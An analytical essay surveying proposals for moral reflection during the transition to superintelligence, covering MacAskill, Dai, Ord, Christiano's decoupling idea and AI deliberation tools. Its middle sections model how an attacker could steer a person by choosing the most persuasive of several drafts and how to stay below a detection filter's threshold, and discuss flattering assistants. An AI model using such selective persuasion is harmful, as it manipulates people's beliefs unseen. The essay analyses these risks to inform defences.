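The long reflection is one possible viatopia, a concept MacAskill frames as a guide to the transition to superintelligence and what follows. He no longer assumes that the reflection must be long, and notes that it might not take much calendar time given how much thinking superintelligence could do. That depends on who does the reflecting. An AI system might get through 10,000 years' worth of arguments in a few months, but a person still needs a weekend to read a long book and perhaps years to change her mind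 about her religion. If people have to follow the arguments and be moved by them, reflection will still take much of the time that superintelligence would otherwise save.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an earlier essay by MacAskill, combines delay with heavy use of AI advice. He guesses that society is more likely to rely too little on AI advice than too much, because of distrust, bureaucracy or institutions' slow adoption of new tools. Yet he also wants to slow the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, and to put off large-scale claims on space resources. He recommends that major new laws lapse unless lawmakers renew them after, say, 20 years, and recalls Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution naturally expires after 19. Such a clause would reduce the danger of an entrenched mistake. If a bad provision does the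 same harm every year, letting it lapse after 20 years instead of 50 cuts the total harm by 60%.

In a 2026 interview, summarized in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill compares the idea to the American Constitutional Convention, which he says locked in a process that allows experiments without locking in a particular result. One reader of his 2026 essay asked why people who have failed so badly at describing utopia should do better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's wilderness analogy partly answers this, since it is easier to agree that war and poverty are bad starting points than to agree on an ideal society. The analogy gives much less support to the hope that better arguments will win. Dai replied that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that AI seems likely to make this worse, or at least not to improve it enough.

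### The Long Self-Correction

Dai's own proposal starts from that doubt. Dai (2026) calls it the Long Self-Correction, and offers it as an alternative to both the long reflection and an AI pause. He thinks the name "long reflection" suggests that people's main problem is a shortage of time to think. In his view people are too flawed at present to build very powerful AI, oversee it or serve as the model for its values. He lists eight flaws:

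- People have no workable moral framework, since all the main theories have serious problems.
- They are bad at philosophy and at long-term strategy.
- They don't realise how bad they are. His examples include the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders wanted to do as much good as possible.
- In practice, morality is partly a contest for status, and in most places careful philosophy loses.
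- People want power and rank, which only some can have, and rarely admit this when they plan for the long-term future.
- They are easy to manipulate, for example through flattery, hero worship or philosophical arguments that merely sound plausible.
- They do not understand what philosophy is, so they do not know how to get better at it.
- They underestimate all of this, and so put too much faith in partial solutions.

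More time does not cure these flaws by itself, since a person who mistakes flattery for insight can do so indefinitely. Dai says that he chose flaws that look hard to fix even with AI assistance or enhanced intelligence. An honest AI adviser might still fail to help, because its user has to assess its arguments with the same judgment that needs correcting. If the system adapts to what she finds convincing, it may reinforce the flaw. Dai also argues in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that a pause of several decades is probably necessary to deal with AI risks other than a takeover by AI.

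His hope rests on the progress people seem to have made on these problems over a very long period, though nobody quite knows how they made it. That progress may continue if humanity preserves the conditions in which it happened and gives no one the power to derail it.

Ord agrees with so much of this that he sees the two proposals as parts of the same thing. He too relies on a messy process of moral improvement through philosophy, politics, religion and civil society. He adds a place for science, since people also need to know what they can achieve and the downsides of each route. He isn't fully convinced by Dai's list, and says he isn't even sure how to make the claim that humans are bad at philosophy meaningful.

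Ord and Dai disagree about the order. Ord would deal with the urgent dangers first, then build good defences, and then reflect. Dai thinks humanity can be secure only once the correction is largely finished, because flawed people can lead even a protected process astray. They might settle on a wrong answer they can no longer escape, or end the process early out of collective overconfidence. Ord replies that such traps would probably develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. That is plausible for traps like an orthodoxy that gradually hardens, which took generations in the past. It is much less plausible if many people form their opinions with the same few AI systems, because a single software update could then change what millions of them hear in the same week.

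Some replies to Dai question the list. One reader points out that FTX looks more like fraud than a philosophical mistake, and that competition for status may also help hold institutions together. This reader sees the difficulty of large-scale cooperation, which Dai mentions only in passing, as the urgent weakness. Another reader asks how anyone would know when humans had become safe, suspects the answer is never, and calls the proposal a non-starter for that reason. Dai acknowledges that the process may fail. But a government that agreed to wait would want to know what it was waiting for, and "until we are wise enough" doesn't specify a date or a test.

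### What calls to slow AI ask for

Dai complains that calls for an AI pause do not say how long the pause should last or what it is for. He presumes that the purpose is to make later AI safer. A reader replied that advocates deliberately leave the purpose open, because people who disagree about the solution can still agree that they need time to find one. Neither Dai nor the reader gives reflection on values as the reason for a pause.

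Other arguments of the past two years mostly fit the same pattern. MacAskill wants to slow the intelligence explosion to give decision-makers and institutions time to understand events and react. One reader critical of his 2026 essay wanted to delay superintelligence until people could make it safe and well controlled. Landemore's proposed citizens' assembly comes closer, since its members would deliberate about how fast AI should develop, but they would not use the time gained to decide what people should want. Dai is the clear exception in 2026. This difference affects when a pause would end. Engineers who wanted time to make AI safe could declare success once they had a system that reliably followed instructions, but Dai thinks flawed people would then start giving it instructions they might later regret.

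### Stagnation, enforcement and the order of ideas

Some critics accept that moral reflection matters but fear that a protected period would make people worse at it. They argue that practical consequences have corrected bad thinking so far. A tribe with foolish beliefs about its prey goes hungry, a firm that misreads its customers loses money, and a state that deceives itself in wartime may be conquered. Without war, growth or the settlement of space, the critics expect that ideas would spread mainly through their appeal. People would adopt beliefs that are fun to hold, or that make believers look good and shame doubters. The critics cite universities as a warning, because academics depend on their peers' opinions and rarely suffer for being wrong. They also argue that if the economy stopped growing, people could gain only at one another's expense, and so would use moral arguments to fight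 for their share.

The critics admit that the long reflection may not prohibit growth, and Ord expects progress to continue, which answers much of that part of the objection. Engineers and doctors would still face problems that they can't solve with bad reasoning. It is also doubtful that competition improves values, since slave-owning empires won wars for thousands of years. But Ord can't dismiss the objection entirely, because he bases his optimism on about three thousand years of moral progress, when states, faiths and firms were rivals. A long reflection would keep some of the conditions behind that progress and remove others, and nobody knows which ones mattered or how much the rivalry contributed.

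In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill suggests that migration could help reveal which societies are better, as people leave bad ones for good ones. He also considers rules to stop any country from becoming populous enough to dominate the rest. But a country popular enough to reach the limit would have to close its borders, and migration would stop providing evidence when that evidence was strongest.

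The economist Robin Hanson (2021) attacks the proposal much more bluntly in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, calling it "spectacularly bad". Ord responds in his 2026 comment that Hanson argues against a straw man, a ban on all new technologies and choices until people have proved them safe or finished reflecting. Ord says neither he nor MacAskill has proposed that. His book supports him, since it asks for caution only about major irreversible steps.

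Even when correctly described, the long reflection has a serious problem. Delaying even one technology for centuries means stopping every government and company able to build it. An authority strong enough to do that could also impose its own values, and might do so before the reflection had begun. Supporters can reply that a civilisation that has reached existential security must already have a way to prevent such acts. But then most of the difficulty falls in the first phase, when humanity is still trying to reach that security. If it becomes safe through worldwide surveillance, for example, it has made one of its most important choices about how to live before the period reserved for such choices.

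The result of the reflection may also depend on the path it takes. In the discussion of Dai's post, one reader argues that what people learn first frames everything they learn later, so someone who reads Eastern philosophy before Western philosophy might reach different conclusions from someone who does the reverse. Small variations in the procedure could produce lasting disagreement, and no amount of extra intelligence would show which order was fair. Another participant, an anti-realist, is less worried. She holds that whatever she arrives at by a process she endorses is what she values, and that choosing the process is part of choosing who to be.

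The first reader answers with an analogy. Someone who spends a century searching for the prime factors of a huge number by the best method he knows can still miss one, or be hypnotised into believing a false answer. Endorsing a method doesn't make its output correct. The anti-realist replies that a number's factors don't depend on the method used to find them, while questions about values may have no such independent answer. Hypnosis seems to be a problem for both of them, though, because an anti-realist also needs a way to distinguish a change of mind she would endorse from one that someone has imposed on her.

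The reader who raised the problem suggests living with it by never optimising too hard for any one set of values, and by starting with changes that nearly everyone accepts, such as ending poverty. He also thinks that moral progress comes from many people with different blind spots correcting one another. If a few AI systems did much of society's thinking, they would weaken that correction by producing many similar opinions. This is a reason to limit AI during the long reflection, separate from the danger that a superintelligence might destroy everything.

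### What waiting costs

Waiting loses some of the future's value even if nothing goes wrong, because distant galaxies pass permanently out of reach as space expands, and stars burn fuel that nobody is using. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has roughly estimated the loss at a billionth of the future's value per year, or 0.001% over 10,000 years. Ord similarly calculates that humanity can wait at most millions of years before it loses an appreciable fraction of the future.

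On these figures, a 10,000-year reflection is worthwhile if it improves the expected value of the future by more than one part in 100,000. That threshold is very low, especially since Christiano guesses that failures of deliberation could reduce the future's expected value by about a fifth.

The estimate assumes that waiting is safe. Suppose instead that a one-in-a-million risk of existential catastrophe remains in every year of the wait:

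| Length of the wait | Value lost to delay | Chance of a catastrophe during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 years | 0.001% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 years | 0.1% | 63% |

At that level of risk, the danger of waiting is about a thousand times the loss from delay for the two shorter periods. This is why Ord insists on safety first. The argument for waiting is also less one-sided than the billionth suggests. With this risk included, a 10,000-year wait would have to reduce the chance of a ruinous mistake by more than one percentage point to be worthwhile. It may still be worthwhile, depending on how much reflection improves decisions.

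Above all, the estimate gives almost no weight to people now alive, because nearly all the value it counts lies in the far future. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, a ten-year delay might cost several hundred million lives. Nobody alive today would see the end of a reflection that lasted centuries. MacAskill raises the choice between speeding up AI to cure disease and slowing down to gain wisdom, but an estimate of lost galaxies can't settle it, because the answer depends partly on whether people who may never exist have the same claim as people who are already ill.

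Delay can benefit the living too. Suppose that rushing to superintelligence carries a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people, that waiting would remove this risk, and that a safe superintelligence would end all other deaths. Rushing then kills 800 million people in expectation, about as many as ordinarily die in a little over 13 years. Someone who cared only about people now alive could accept a delay of about that length, but not one of centuries unless narrower tools delivered most of the medical benefits in the meantime. One reader of Dai's post suggests that advocates of a pause should promise that existing models will still be used to produce new medicines while more advanced AI is restricted. Whether that promise is realistic depends on how many cures need superintelligence, which nobody yet knows.

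## Using AI to shield human deliberation

A long wait requires someone to stop every government and company that wants to move first. In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, which the Alignment Newsletter summarized in 2021, Paul Christiano instead proposes letting them compete through AI systems while people do the deliberating themselves.

### Competing by proxy

Christiano contrasts deliberation with competition, such as making money, running political campaigns, advertising and fighting wars. He worries that competition changes the people who take part. It favours those who are good at winning, and it pushes participants to rely on whatever AI is available first and to adopt whichever ideas spread best. He uses "decoupling" to mean arranging things so that the contest for power does not affect the conclusions people reach.

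He illustrates this with two rivals, Alice and Bob, who disagree about what they want. Without AI, they could compete now and deliberate later, but by then years of fighting would have changed them both. With AI, each could have systems earn money, fend off attacks and gather resources on their behalf. Alice need not know her ultimate goals first, since money and security are useful for almost any goal. She can think and talk at an ordinary human pace, and later tell her AI how to use what it has gathered.

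This works only if Alice's AI is trying to do what she wants, which Christiano calls intent alignment. The AI must also be able to keep up with Bob's in competition and protect her from the harm that competition causes. If it isn't aligned, Alice's best strategy may be to empower systems that end up competing with her too, and the future would then reflect whatever goals such systems tend to have.

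Christiano expects explosive economic growth within 50 to 100 years, and possibly much sooner. Yet he imagines many people living recognizable lives during it, less hungry and less sick, raising children and changing their moral views gradually. They would be slow to alter their own minds even when technology allowed it. This resembles the long reflection, except that the economy around them keeps accelerating.

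Whether such a life counts as an AI-free space depends on what the AI does. An AI that defends Alice's house or manages her savings adds nothing to her deliberation, but one that chooses which messages she reads could influence it a great deal.

### Why Christiano prefers this to a pause

Christiano treats a pause as a special case of decoupling, in which deliberation finishes before competition starts. He doesn't dismiss the idea, but he thinks it would be hard to achieve because rivals would have to stop both fighting and any economic development that could give one of them an advantage later. A pause would also shift the balance of power, for example by making a lead in AI less valuable, so whoever held the lead would resist it. He therefore thinks people need a stopgap that doesn't depend on a pause.

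Decoupling would also leave some people worse off. Limits on advertising would hurt people with a lot of money to spend on it. People who simply want something to spread from Earth through the universe would lose because competition already favours that outcome.

One reader of the essay raised a more basic difficulty. An AI that acts for Alice has to know what she intends, and competition tends to produce situations nobody has thought about. Suppose her AI asks whether it may secretly influence Bob's allies before his AI does the same to hers. She may have no settled view, but she has to answer quickly, so her rivals have forced her to decide a moral question she had hoped to think about for years. She could give her AI general instructions in advance, but they would help only in situations she had foreseen.

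Time is also a problem. Christiano pictured people deliberating for a decade or more, perhaps a generation, but later acknowledged that this might be unrealistic. His best guess, which he thought was probably wrong, was that people would finish at different times over years or decades. Quick early agreements would keep slower thinkers from falling far behind. Decoupling may therefore also need a treaty, though a narrower one than a pause would, because the treaty would only have to protect people's shares, not stop development.

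The contest could also spoil negotiations between the two rivals. While neither knows who will win, each has reason to promise to treat the other with respect. If their AIs race while they talk slowly, one rival may become far more powerful before they have agreed on anything, and would then no longer have that reason. Christiano suggests they could agree early not to look at the result until they have settled terms. He calls ideas of this kind weird and says he has no real answer to the problem.

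### Persuasion and the limits of decoupling

Persuasion worries Christiano more. Alice can't deliberate well alone, because Bob knows things she doesn't and may have better arguments. But every conversation gives Bob an opportunity to filter what he tells her or play on her fears. Christiano concedes that persuasion fits neither of his two categories. It also brings back the race he hoped to avoid. If Bob gets smarter faster than Alice, he can manipulate her more easily, so she has a reason to hurry too. Intent alignment doesn't help, because an AI that does what Bob wants will help him convert Alice to his views.

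He offers two partial remedies. In one, Alice and Bob deliberate separately, potentially for a very long time, while their AIs continue to deal with each other. They would learn nothing from one another, and reuniting could be hard because either might have decided to deceive the other. To rebuild trust, they might share detailed records of their time apart, or each join a new community formed for this purpose from people with a trustworthy history. Physical isolation would also be difficult to enforce.

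The second remedy is an early agreement not to race ahead or use certain kinds of manipulation. A whole society could adopt such a rule, or divide into communities that each set their own. People would need to agree before they suspected one another, and someone would have to define manipulation clearly enough to enforce the ban. Wei Dai replied that in a sane civilization many people would already be studying how to do this, and that almost nobody was. Christiano was more optimistic but agreed that the problem was surprisingly neglected. He thought the value lost to bad deliberation was comparable in importance to AI alignment, and guessed that the problem received between a tenth and a hundredth of the investment that alignment did.

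### The debate about filters

Dai and Christiano argued about the defences in more detail when discussing Christiano's story about AI going wrong. Dai asked how people could avoid AI-written propaganda without retreating into a bubble of trusted people and machines.

Christiano's answer was first to control his own attention. He would ignore strangers' messages, and he thought attackers usually could not force information in front of him, just as they cannot freely shoot at people today. AI systems would read most messages before he did and tell him what effect the sender intended. Senders who wanted his attention would also put down a deposit or accept legal liability for outcomes that he would judge harmful on reflection. Attackers would then face a penalty even if Christiano discovered the manipulation too late.

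He also argued that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. Suppose an attacker produces 1,000 drafts and uses a model to find the one most likely to make him sign a petition. A defender with an equally good model can run the same prediction on the message that arrives and see that it is unusually effective. He compared the problem to cybersecurity and thought it might be too hard for civilization to cope with, though not especially hard in principle.

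The comparison works best for attacks that exploit an error the defender can name. If a message contains a false claim, the AI can explain the mistake. If it contains a threat, the AI can help its user keep to her policy for dealing with threats. But predicting that she will sign after reading a message doesn't establish whether the message would trick her or give her a good reason to sign. Christiano's version requires the defender to recognize that the message works for a reason its reader would not endorse, which is much harder to judge.

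The defence would also protect people unequally. Christiano expected some people to be more careful than others, as they already are with computers. He expected the most easily manipulated to lose their influence over the future for a while, and many of them to regain it later, for instance through states that cared about their welfare. This fits poorly with the lottery that fills a citizens' assembly, which gives easily swayed people the same chance of a seat as anyone else.

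Dai then described an attack without any obvious lie or threat. The attacker tells an AI to talk to Christiano in the attacker's name, possibly for years, to maximize the chance that he adopts some religion, ideology or moral theory and passes it on to his friends. The AI imitates a normal conversation about what is right. It may well lead him to a false philosophical conclusion that neither he nor his AI can recognize as false. They could recognize it only if someone had worked out which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true answers in philosophy, a problem Dai calls metaphilosophy.

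Dai imagined a filter that models what an uncompromised person would naturally say and treats departures from it as signs of an attack. Suppose that Dai honestly changes his mind in a way the model did not predict. His own AI warns him that if he tells Christiano, Christiano's AI will trust him less and may block him. He has a reason to keep quiet, and so does everyone else with an unexpected thought. The spread of moral views would then depend more on what the filters predicted and less on what people had worked out for themselves. A filter built on the ordinary opinions of 1700 would probably have flagged an early abolitionist. The error could also become permanent, because the filter would treat anyone who proposed correcting it as an attacker.

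Christiano replied that he would instead have AI examine the likely effects of a message, without trying to judge whether an attacker had compromised its sender. He later realized that he and Dai had different attacks in mind. He had been thinking of people attacked during their ordinary business, while Dai was thinking of people working together on moral questions that none of them could answer alone, when some of them might be sabotaging the work. Christiano accepted that in this case his proposal would look a lot like Dai's filter.

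His preferred solution was to postpone collective moral deliberation until the most dangerous period had passed. Until then, people would tell their AIs not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. This works only if people would stop arguing about morality and communities could recover their trust in one another afterwards. He worried more about the first condition, and rightly, since a period of rapid and frightening change would give people more to argue about than usual. Postponement also brings back part of the pause, though it stops moral argument instead of the economy.

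### A model of the attack

Christiano set out the logic of the defence with a simple model that separates three judgments:

- *X* is the judgment that a person would reach after an ideal process of deliberation.
- *X'* is the judgment she actually reaches, in a real society with all its noise and pressure.
- *X''* is her AI's best estimate of *X* after it has observed *X'*, and is what the AI acts on.

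An attacker sends her a message, *M*, that distorts *X'*, hoping that *X''* will move with it. Christiano claims that if the AI has all the attacker's information, the attacker can't push *X''* in a direction he can predict, because a rational estimate already reflects every change its holder can foresee. If the attacker could foresee that *X''* would rise, the AI could foresee it too, and would already have raised its estimate.

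Suppose Alice is deciding, on a scale from 0 to 100, how important it is that a human judge passes a prison sentence. Her AI's first estimate of *X* is 60. The attacker's message raises her answer by 8 points, to 70. The AI can predict this effect as well as the attacker can, so it subtracts 8 and treats her answer as 62. If it gives that answer and its own earlier estimate equal weight, *X''* is 61, the same as it would have been without the message. In practice the effect would vary from person to person, so the AI could not subtract it exactly. Her answer would then be weaker evidence about *X*, and the AI should give it less weight.

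The defence protects the AI's estimate, but Alice still thinks the answer is 70. If the AI acts on 61, it overrules her present opinion in favour of one she might have held, and if it obeys her, it acts on 70, as the attacker wanted. Christiano lists this as one of the model's simplifications, since he expects real AI systems to defer to people in a very different way from treating their judgments as evidence. He also admits that nobody has defined the ideal process meant to produce *X*. Other people's behaviour is evidence about *X* too, so an attacker who knows something about them that the defender doesn't has an advantage. The model assumes that the defender is as capable as the attacker, but an ordinary person with a cheap assistant might not be as capable as a government.

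### How small pushes add up

The problem of other people's knowledge is easiest to see in the attack Christiano described to make Dai's worry concrete. The attacker samples several things a person might plausibly say, and sends whichever one moves Alice furthest towards the attacker's preferred conclusion.

Suppose that natural messages shift her view by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the shifts follow a bell curve, with positive shifts moving her towards the attacker's preferred conclusion. If the attacker drafts five messages each time and sends the most favourable, each shift is the largest of five random draws, which averages about 1.16. An honest person could have written any of the five, but her view moves towards the conclusion much faster than it would by chance.

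| Messages | Average shift under attack | Typical chance variation without attack | Shift divided by chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 23.3 | 4.5 | 5.2 |

The attacker's pushes all go the same way, so they add up. Random pushes partly cancel, so chance variation grows only with the square root of the number of messages. One message gives almost no evidence of an attack, but after twenty the shift is about 23, against chance variation of about 4.5. Honest messages of this kind would produce a shift that large only about once in ten million conversations. Christiano's defender would therefore notice that the errors kept pointing in one direction and treat the next favourable message as more harmful.

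An attacker could lower the risk of detection by drafting two versions of each message and sending the better one. This would shift Alice by about 11 over twenty messages, or 2.5 times the chance variation. A filter strict enough to catch that would also flag roughly six in 1,000 honest conversations.

The greater difficulty is that the calculation assumes honest messages average 0. Suppose Alice is writing to a probation officer who has spent 20 years watching how prisoners respond to their sentences, and who has good reasons for her view. Her honest messages might shift Alice by 1.16 each on average, or about 23 over twenty messages. Alice's AI would observe the same drift in both cases. The difference is the four drafts that the attacker discarded each time, which only he has seen. The effects of the attacker's messages would vary somewhat less than those of random ones, but so might the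 effects of messages from someone arguing consistently for one view.

The AI could generate its own samples of what an honest person might say, find that they average 0, and conclude that the probation officer is manipulating Alice. But the samples reflect only what is already in the AI's model, and the officer is valuable because she knows something the model doesn't contain. This leads back to Dai's objection that filters would block the unexpected.

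Christiano accepted that a defender might not be able to tell a surprising run of favourable arguments from a conclusion that deliberation rationally supports. He thought this could happen only if the right answer depended on things other people know that you and your AI don't, or if you had chosen to defer to a process that includes other people. But those conditions are common. Testimony like that given to Ireland's assembly on abortion is valuable partly because its members could not have predicted it.

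*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by AI, treats rational persuasion and manipulation as separate kinds of persuasion. The best-of-five attacker is hard to classify this way because each of his messages might pass as rational persuasion, and the manipulation lies entirely in how he chose it. A rule that judged messages one at a time would miss him, so an agreement against manipulation would have to cover how people select what they say. Lawyers and campaigners also select their arguments, so its drafters would have to decide how much selection to allow.

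### When the filter is the persuader

*Risks from AI persuasion*, a 2021 essay, also recommends AI systems that separate manipulative from informative content, so that people can filter what they read. But one danger it describes is an assistant that does this. The assistant reliably helps someone with everyday matters that she can check, so she comes to trust it more than her friends on matters she can't check. She lets it summarize the news and becomes locked in to the product. An attacker who wanted to change her mind would then do better to influence the assistant than to send her messages.

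This can happen without anyone intending it. The essay warns that training AI on simple customer feedback will tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce what they already believe. A filter that users rate could go wrong in the same way, because users may rate it lower for letting through a good argument they dislike. The essay argues that even careful efforts to make AI truthful will struggle to avoid locking in people's existing biases and assumptions.

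If AI becomes very effective at persuasion, people may allow themselves and their children only content that matches their ideology, for fear that someone else's AI will convert them. In the extreme case, society splits into isolated groups that can no longer reason or cooperate with one another. Each group's filter would protect its members as they had asked, but moral progress that depends on contact between groups would stop. Christiano's proposal that Alice and Bob should separate could lead to the same result if many people separated and few came back.

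The essay nevertheless estimates that persuasion, considered separately from the alignment problem, is perhaps a tenth as large a threat as standard alignment failure. The two overlap, so the essay also suggests that about a quarter of the catastrophic scenarios resembling alignment failure would involve significant persuasion across society. These are rough guesses, and experiments are needed to measure how strongly AI changes people's views.

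### Guesses about what bad deliberation could cost

Dai and Christiano also guessed how much of the future's potential value humanity will lose because people fail to deliberate well. Dai thought it was easily more than 50%. Christiano thought it was about 20%, with 10% from "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and 10% from "hard" ones. Neither derived his figure from data, and Christiano stressed that his categories had fuzzy borders. His figures cover all kinds of bad deliberation, so they do not directly contradict the lower estimate for persuasion in *Risks from AI persuasion*.

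Much of the disagreement concerns what happens to people who adopt bad ideas. Dai observed that Christiano must expect almost everyone to abandon them eventually, and asked what would make that happen. Dai suspects that competition has been a major reason people abandon bad ideas. Christiano shares part of the concern, because under perfect decoupling even a community with absurd beliefs keeps its resources and could go on to direct a large part of the future.

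Some critics of the long reflection fear that people reason worse when bad ideas have no consequences for them. Dai went further and argued that deliberation may have progressed as far as it has only because of competition. He argues that today's standards of reasoning came out of the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match European living standards. Without that pressure, he expects standards to drift much as clothing fashions do, because people also use beliefs to signal who they are. New technology can also unintentionally disrupt good habits of reasoning, as he thinks cable news and social media have done. The same doubt about unaided human judgment underlies his Long Self-Correction.

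Another reader of the essay asked what would motivate people to think at all. People argue partly to look intelligent or loyal, which helps them gain status, allies and partners. If AI competed for these things on their behalf, some of that motive might disappear, and nobody knows whether discussion would become more honest or lazier.

Christiano saw little evidence that societies slide backwards permanently. He noted that many historical cases of severe decline involved violence and insecure property, which decoupling is supposed to prevent. This is a reasonable reply to examples from history, but history can't settle the matter because nobody has observed a rich and secure society with almost no competition. Christiano thought that competitive pressure might halve the losses from easy failures, so by his figures a world that gave it up entirely would suffer a moderate loss of about five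 percentage points. On Dai's view the loss could be several times larger.

Christiano would try to keep some of the discipline without the wars. States might compete to be good places to live, or a society might temporarily restrict people's choices and relax the restrictions once people showed enough competence. He was most inclined to restrict certain binding commitments that AI could make possible, because he thought the power to lock in a poor view was the main source of the easy failures. For example, a parent might instruct an AI to make sure her descendants never question her religion. Banning such instructions would leave her descendants free to change their minds, whether Dai or Christiano is right about how often people do, though it would not make anyone reason better.

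## The case for AI as partner or successor in reflection

Christiano wants AI to protect people's deliberation while contributing as little as possible to it. Other writers want AI to take part, but they disagree about how much to hand over to it. The most cautious want a helper that questions people and leaves the judgment to them. Some researchers have built AI delegates that deliberate in a person's absence. The boldest proposal is an AI successor that would make most of humanity's important moral decisions.

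### Helpers that question people

In the position paper *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) begin with how few people get to deliberate. A citizens' assembly typically seats 50 to 200 members, and organisers must pay for facilitators and a venue. Online, a language model can prompt thousands of participants to reflect, group their comments and filter out abuse, and each extra participant costs little beyond the computing. Besides Lazar and Manuali's arm's-length rule for formal decisions, the paper sets four principles for using such models in public discussion:

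- Agency and autonomy: AI should inform people's choices without making them or pressing people toward a conclusion.
- Mutual respect: AI should help opponents talk civilly without suppressing their disagreement.
- Equality and inclusiveness: everyone should be able to contribute, whatever their language or education, and no person, bot or elite should dominate.
- Augmentation: AI should help people find information and express their views, but citizens should keep the responsibilities of citizenship.

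Enríquez and colleagues leave transparency off the list because a system could disclose how it works and still manipulate people. They leave out user satisfaction because people may prefer agreement to being challenged. In experiments they cite, flattering chatbots made users' attitudes more extreme and more certain, yet users thought the chatbots were unbiased.

Augmentation is the principle that limits AI most. It allows AI to make information easier to get, but not to spare people the work of understanding one another and changing their minds. Enríquez and colleagues therefore distinguish AI that finds agreement among statements people wrote from AI that writes the agreement itself. This distinction counts against AI mediators, whatever gains experiments have shown. But a program that writes nothing and only picks ten of 4,000 comments as common ground also makes a large choice.

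The paper argues, in answer to sceptics, that the real choice is between AI designed for good deliberation and AI designed to keep people scrolling. This is a fair description of online debate, where social media is the likely alternative, but it doesn't fit the 96 citizens drafting an article on AI, who can meet in a room. The paper accepts that meeting in person remains the gold standard, and objects mainly that it can't reach whole populations. It also concedes that the evidence shows only that parts of the approach can work in carefully designed settings.

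In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus describes a dilemma that suggests why individuals might need AI's help with reflection. People face more and more choices, and those who refuse AI will have to compete with those who use it, so they risk losing agency, the ability to act effectively. People who let AI steer them risk losing autonomy, the ability to make judgments that are their own. Koralus calls this second outcome "autocomplete for life".

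Koralus models the second danger on the nudge, a way of presenting a choice that affects what people do without removing any option. An employer who enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out is nudging them, but they can all see the policy and argue about it. AI could nudge each person differently on almost any decision. If one shopper sees a warning about sugar and another doesn't, they have no shared experience to complain about. He adds that people partly discover what they value by making decisions, so a system that narrows their options may also narrow their values.

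Koralus wants AI to act like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student has faced the main questions but doesn't try to convert her. The student may never learn what the tutor thinks, and may end up disagreeing with the tutor without either having failed. Koralus bases this on "erotetic equilibrium" ("erotetic" means "to do with questions"), a state in which a person's judgment would survive an appropriate range of further questions. For example, someone might think that knowledge is justified true belief. A tutor then asks about a person who glances at a stopped watch at noon and correctly believes that it is noon. Most people conclude that he doesn't know the time and revise their definition, and the revision is their own even though the tutor's question prompted it.

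An experiment by Enríquez and colleagues lends this some support. A chatbot asked users to set out arguments for their views and introduced no outside information. The users' positions became less extreme, apparently because they considered other perspectives, and they felt as much in control as participants in the other conditions. But feeling in control is weak evidence of being in control, as in Aoyama's worry about the assembly member who mistakes the system's coherence for her own.

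Questions can steer people too. A chatbot might ask a member of the 96 whether she would still want a human judge who made twice as many mistakes, and never ask who would profit from replacing him. Koralus accepts that a sophist can look like a philosopher, and that a tutor's own opinion guides the choice of questions. He therefore requires the system itself to seek truth, using questions that communities of serious inquirers have come to regard as important. The member can then partly test her conclusion by taking it to a tutor from a different community and seeing whether it holds up, though she still has to decide which communities are serious.

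### Tools for reflection, and how much character to give them

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough research note, describes five tools that would help people make decisions they endorse. Three of them choose what a user reads, teach her a subject or brief her before a decision. The other two bear more directly on values:

- Reflection scaffolding is a patient AI coach that asks probing questions and pushes back. It helps the user separate what she wants from what she thinks she should want.
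- A guardian angel runs in the background of email, chat and documents. It warns the user when she is about to do something she may regret, such as sending an angry email, and offers to rewrite it or delay it.

Forethought would judge such tools by what users endorse later, not by what pleases them at the time. That works well for the angry email, because its sender will probably have calmed down by the next day, but badly if the coach has changed the values the user judges by. The guardian angel also nudges people by design. Koralus would ask whose agent it is, and would presumably worry less about one the user chose and controls than about one her employer installed.

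Forethought expects that some of the people who would gain most from a reflection coach will be among the least likely to use one, because fixed beliefs make it hard to start. It worries especially about decision-makers in governments and AI companies. It also concedes that dedicated tools may be no better than ordinary chatbots, in which case the character of those chatbots would matter most.

MacAskill thinks AI character is among the most important and neglected influences on the future. He told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in February 2026 that AI systems could range from a hammer, which does whatever its user wants, to beings that pursue only their own goals. He favors systems in between, which would have "prosocial drives", such as helping users reflect on their values and consider other people, but would not promote a particular moral view. They might nudge a user towards something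 she would prefer on reflection, or something that clearly benefits society and requires her to give up little that she cares about.

Wiblin replied that many people find this creepy, and that those who don't may just like the values the company has chosen so far. MacAskill's answer is to keep the drives broad and uncontroversial. That works for a user planning to cheat on his partner, since few people will object if the AI asks him to think about her. It works less well in a debate about punishment, where an AI that asks members to think about others has to mention either the prisoner or the victim first, and that choice already favours one side. MacAskill himself points out that a handful of companies now decide such things, and Wiblin added that it may be a handful of people inside them.

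### Delegates: what happened on Habermolt

Even with AI helpers, people still have to read, write and come back. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that removes most of this work by sending an AI agent to deliberate for each user.

The agent first interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text file. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations, joins those where it judges it knows enough about her views, and writes an opinion in her name. Agents can also propose group statements, and every agent ranks all the proposals. The Schulze method, a voting rule, then compares the proposals in pairs to select a winner. Anyone can join late, and the website recalculates the result whenever a ranking changes. A user can edit or withdraw anything her agent wrote. A weekly email shows her one action that a language model picked out as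 likely to misrepresent her.

By May 2026, the platform had accumulated 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means practically identical:

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From stored memory, without involving the user | 0.745 | 766 |
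| By an agent that the user ran elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After interviewing the user on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

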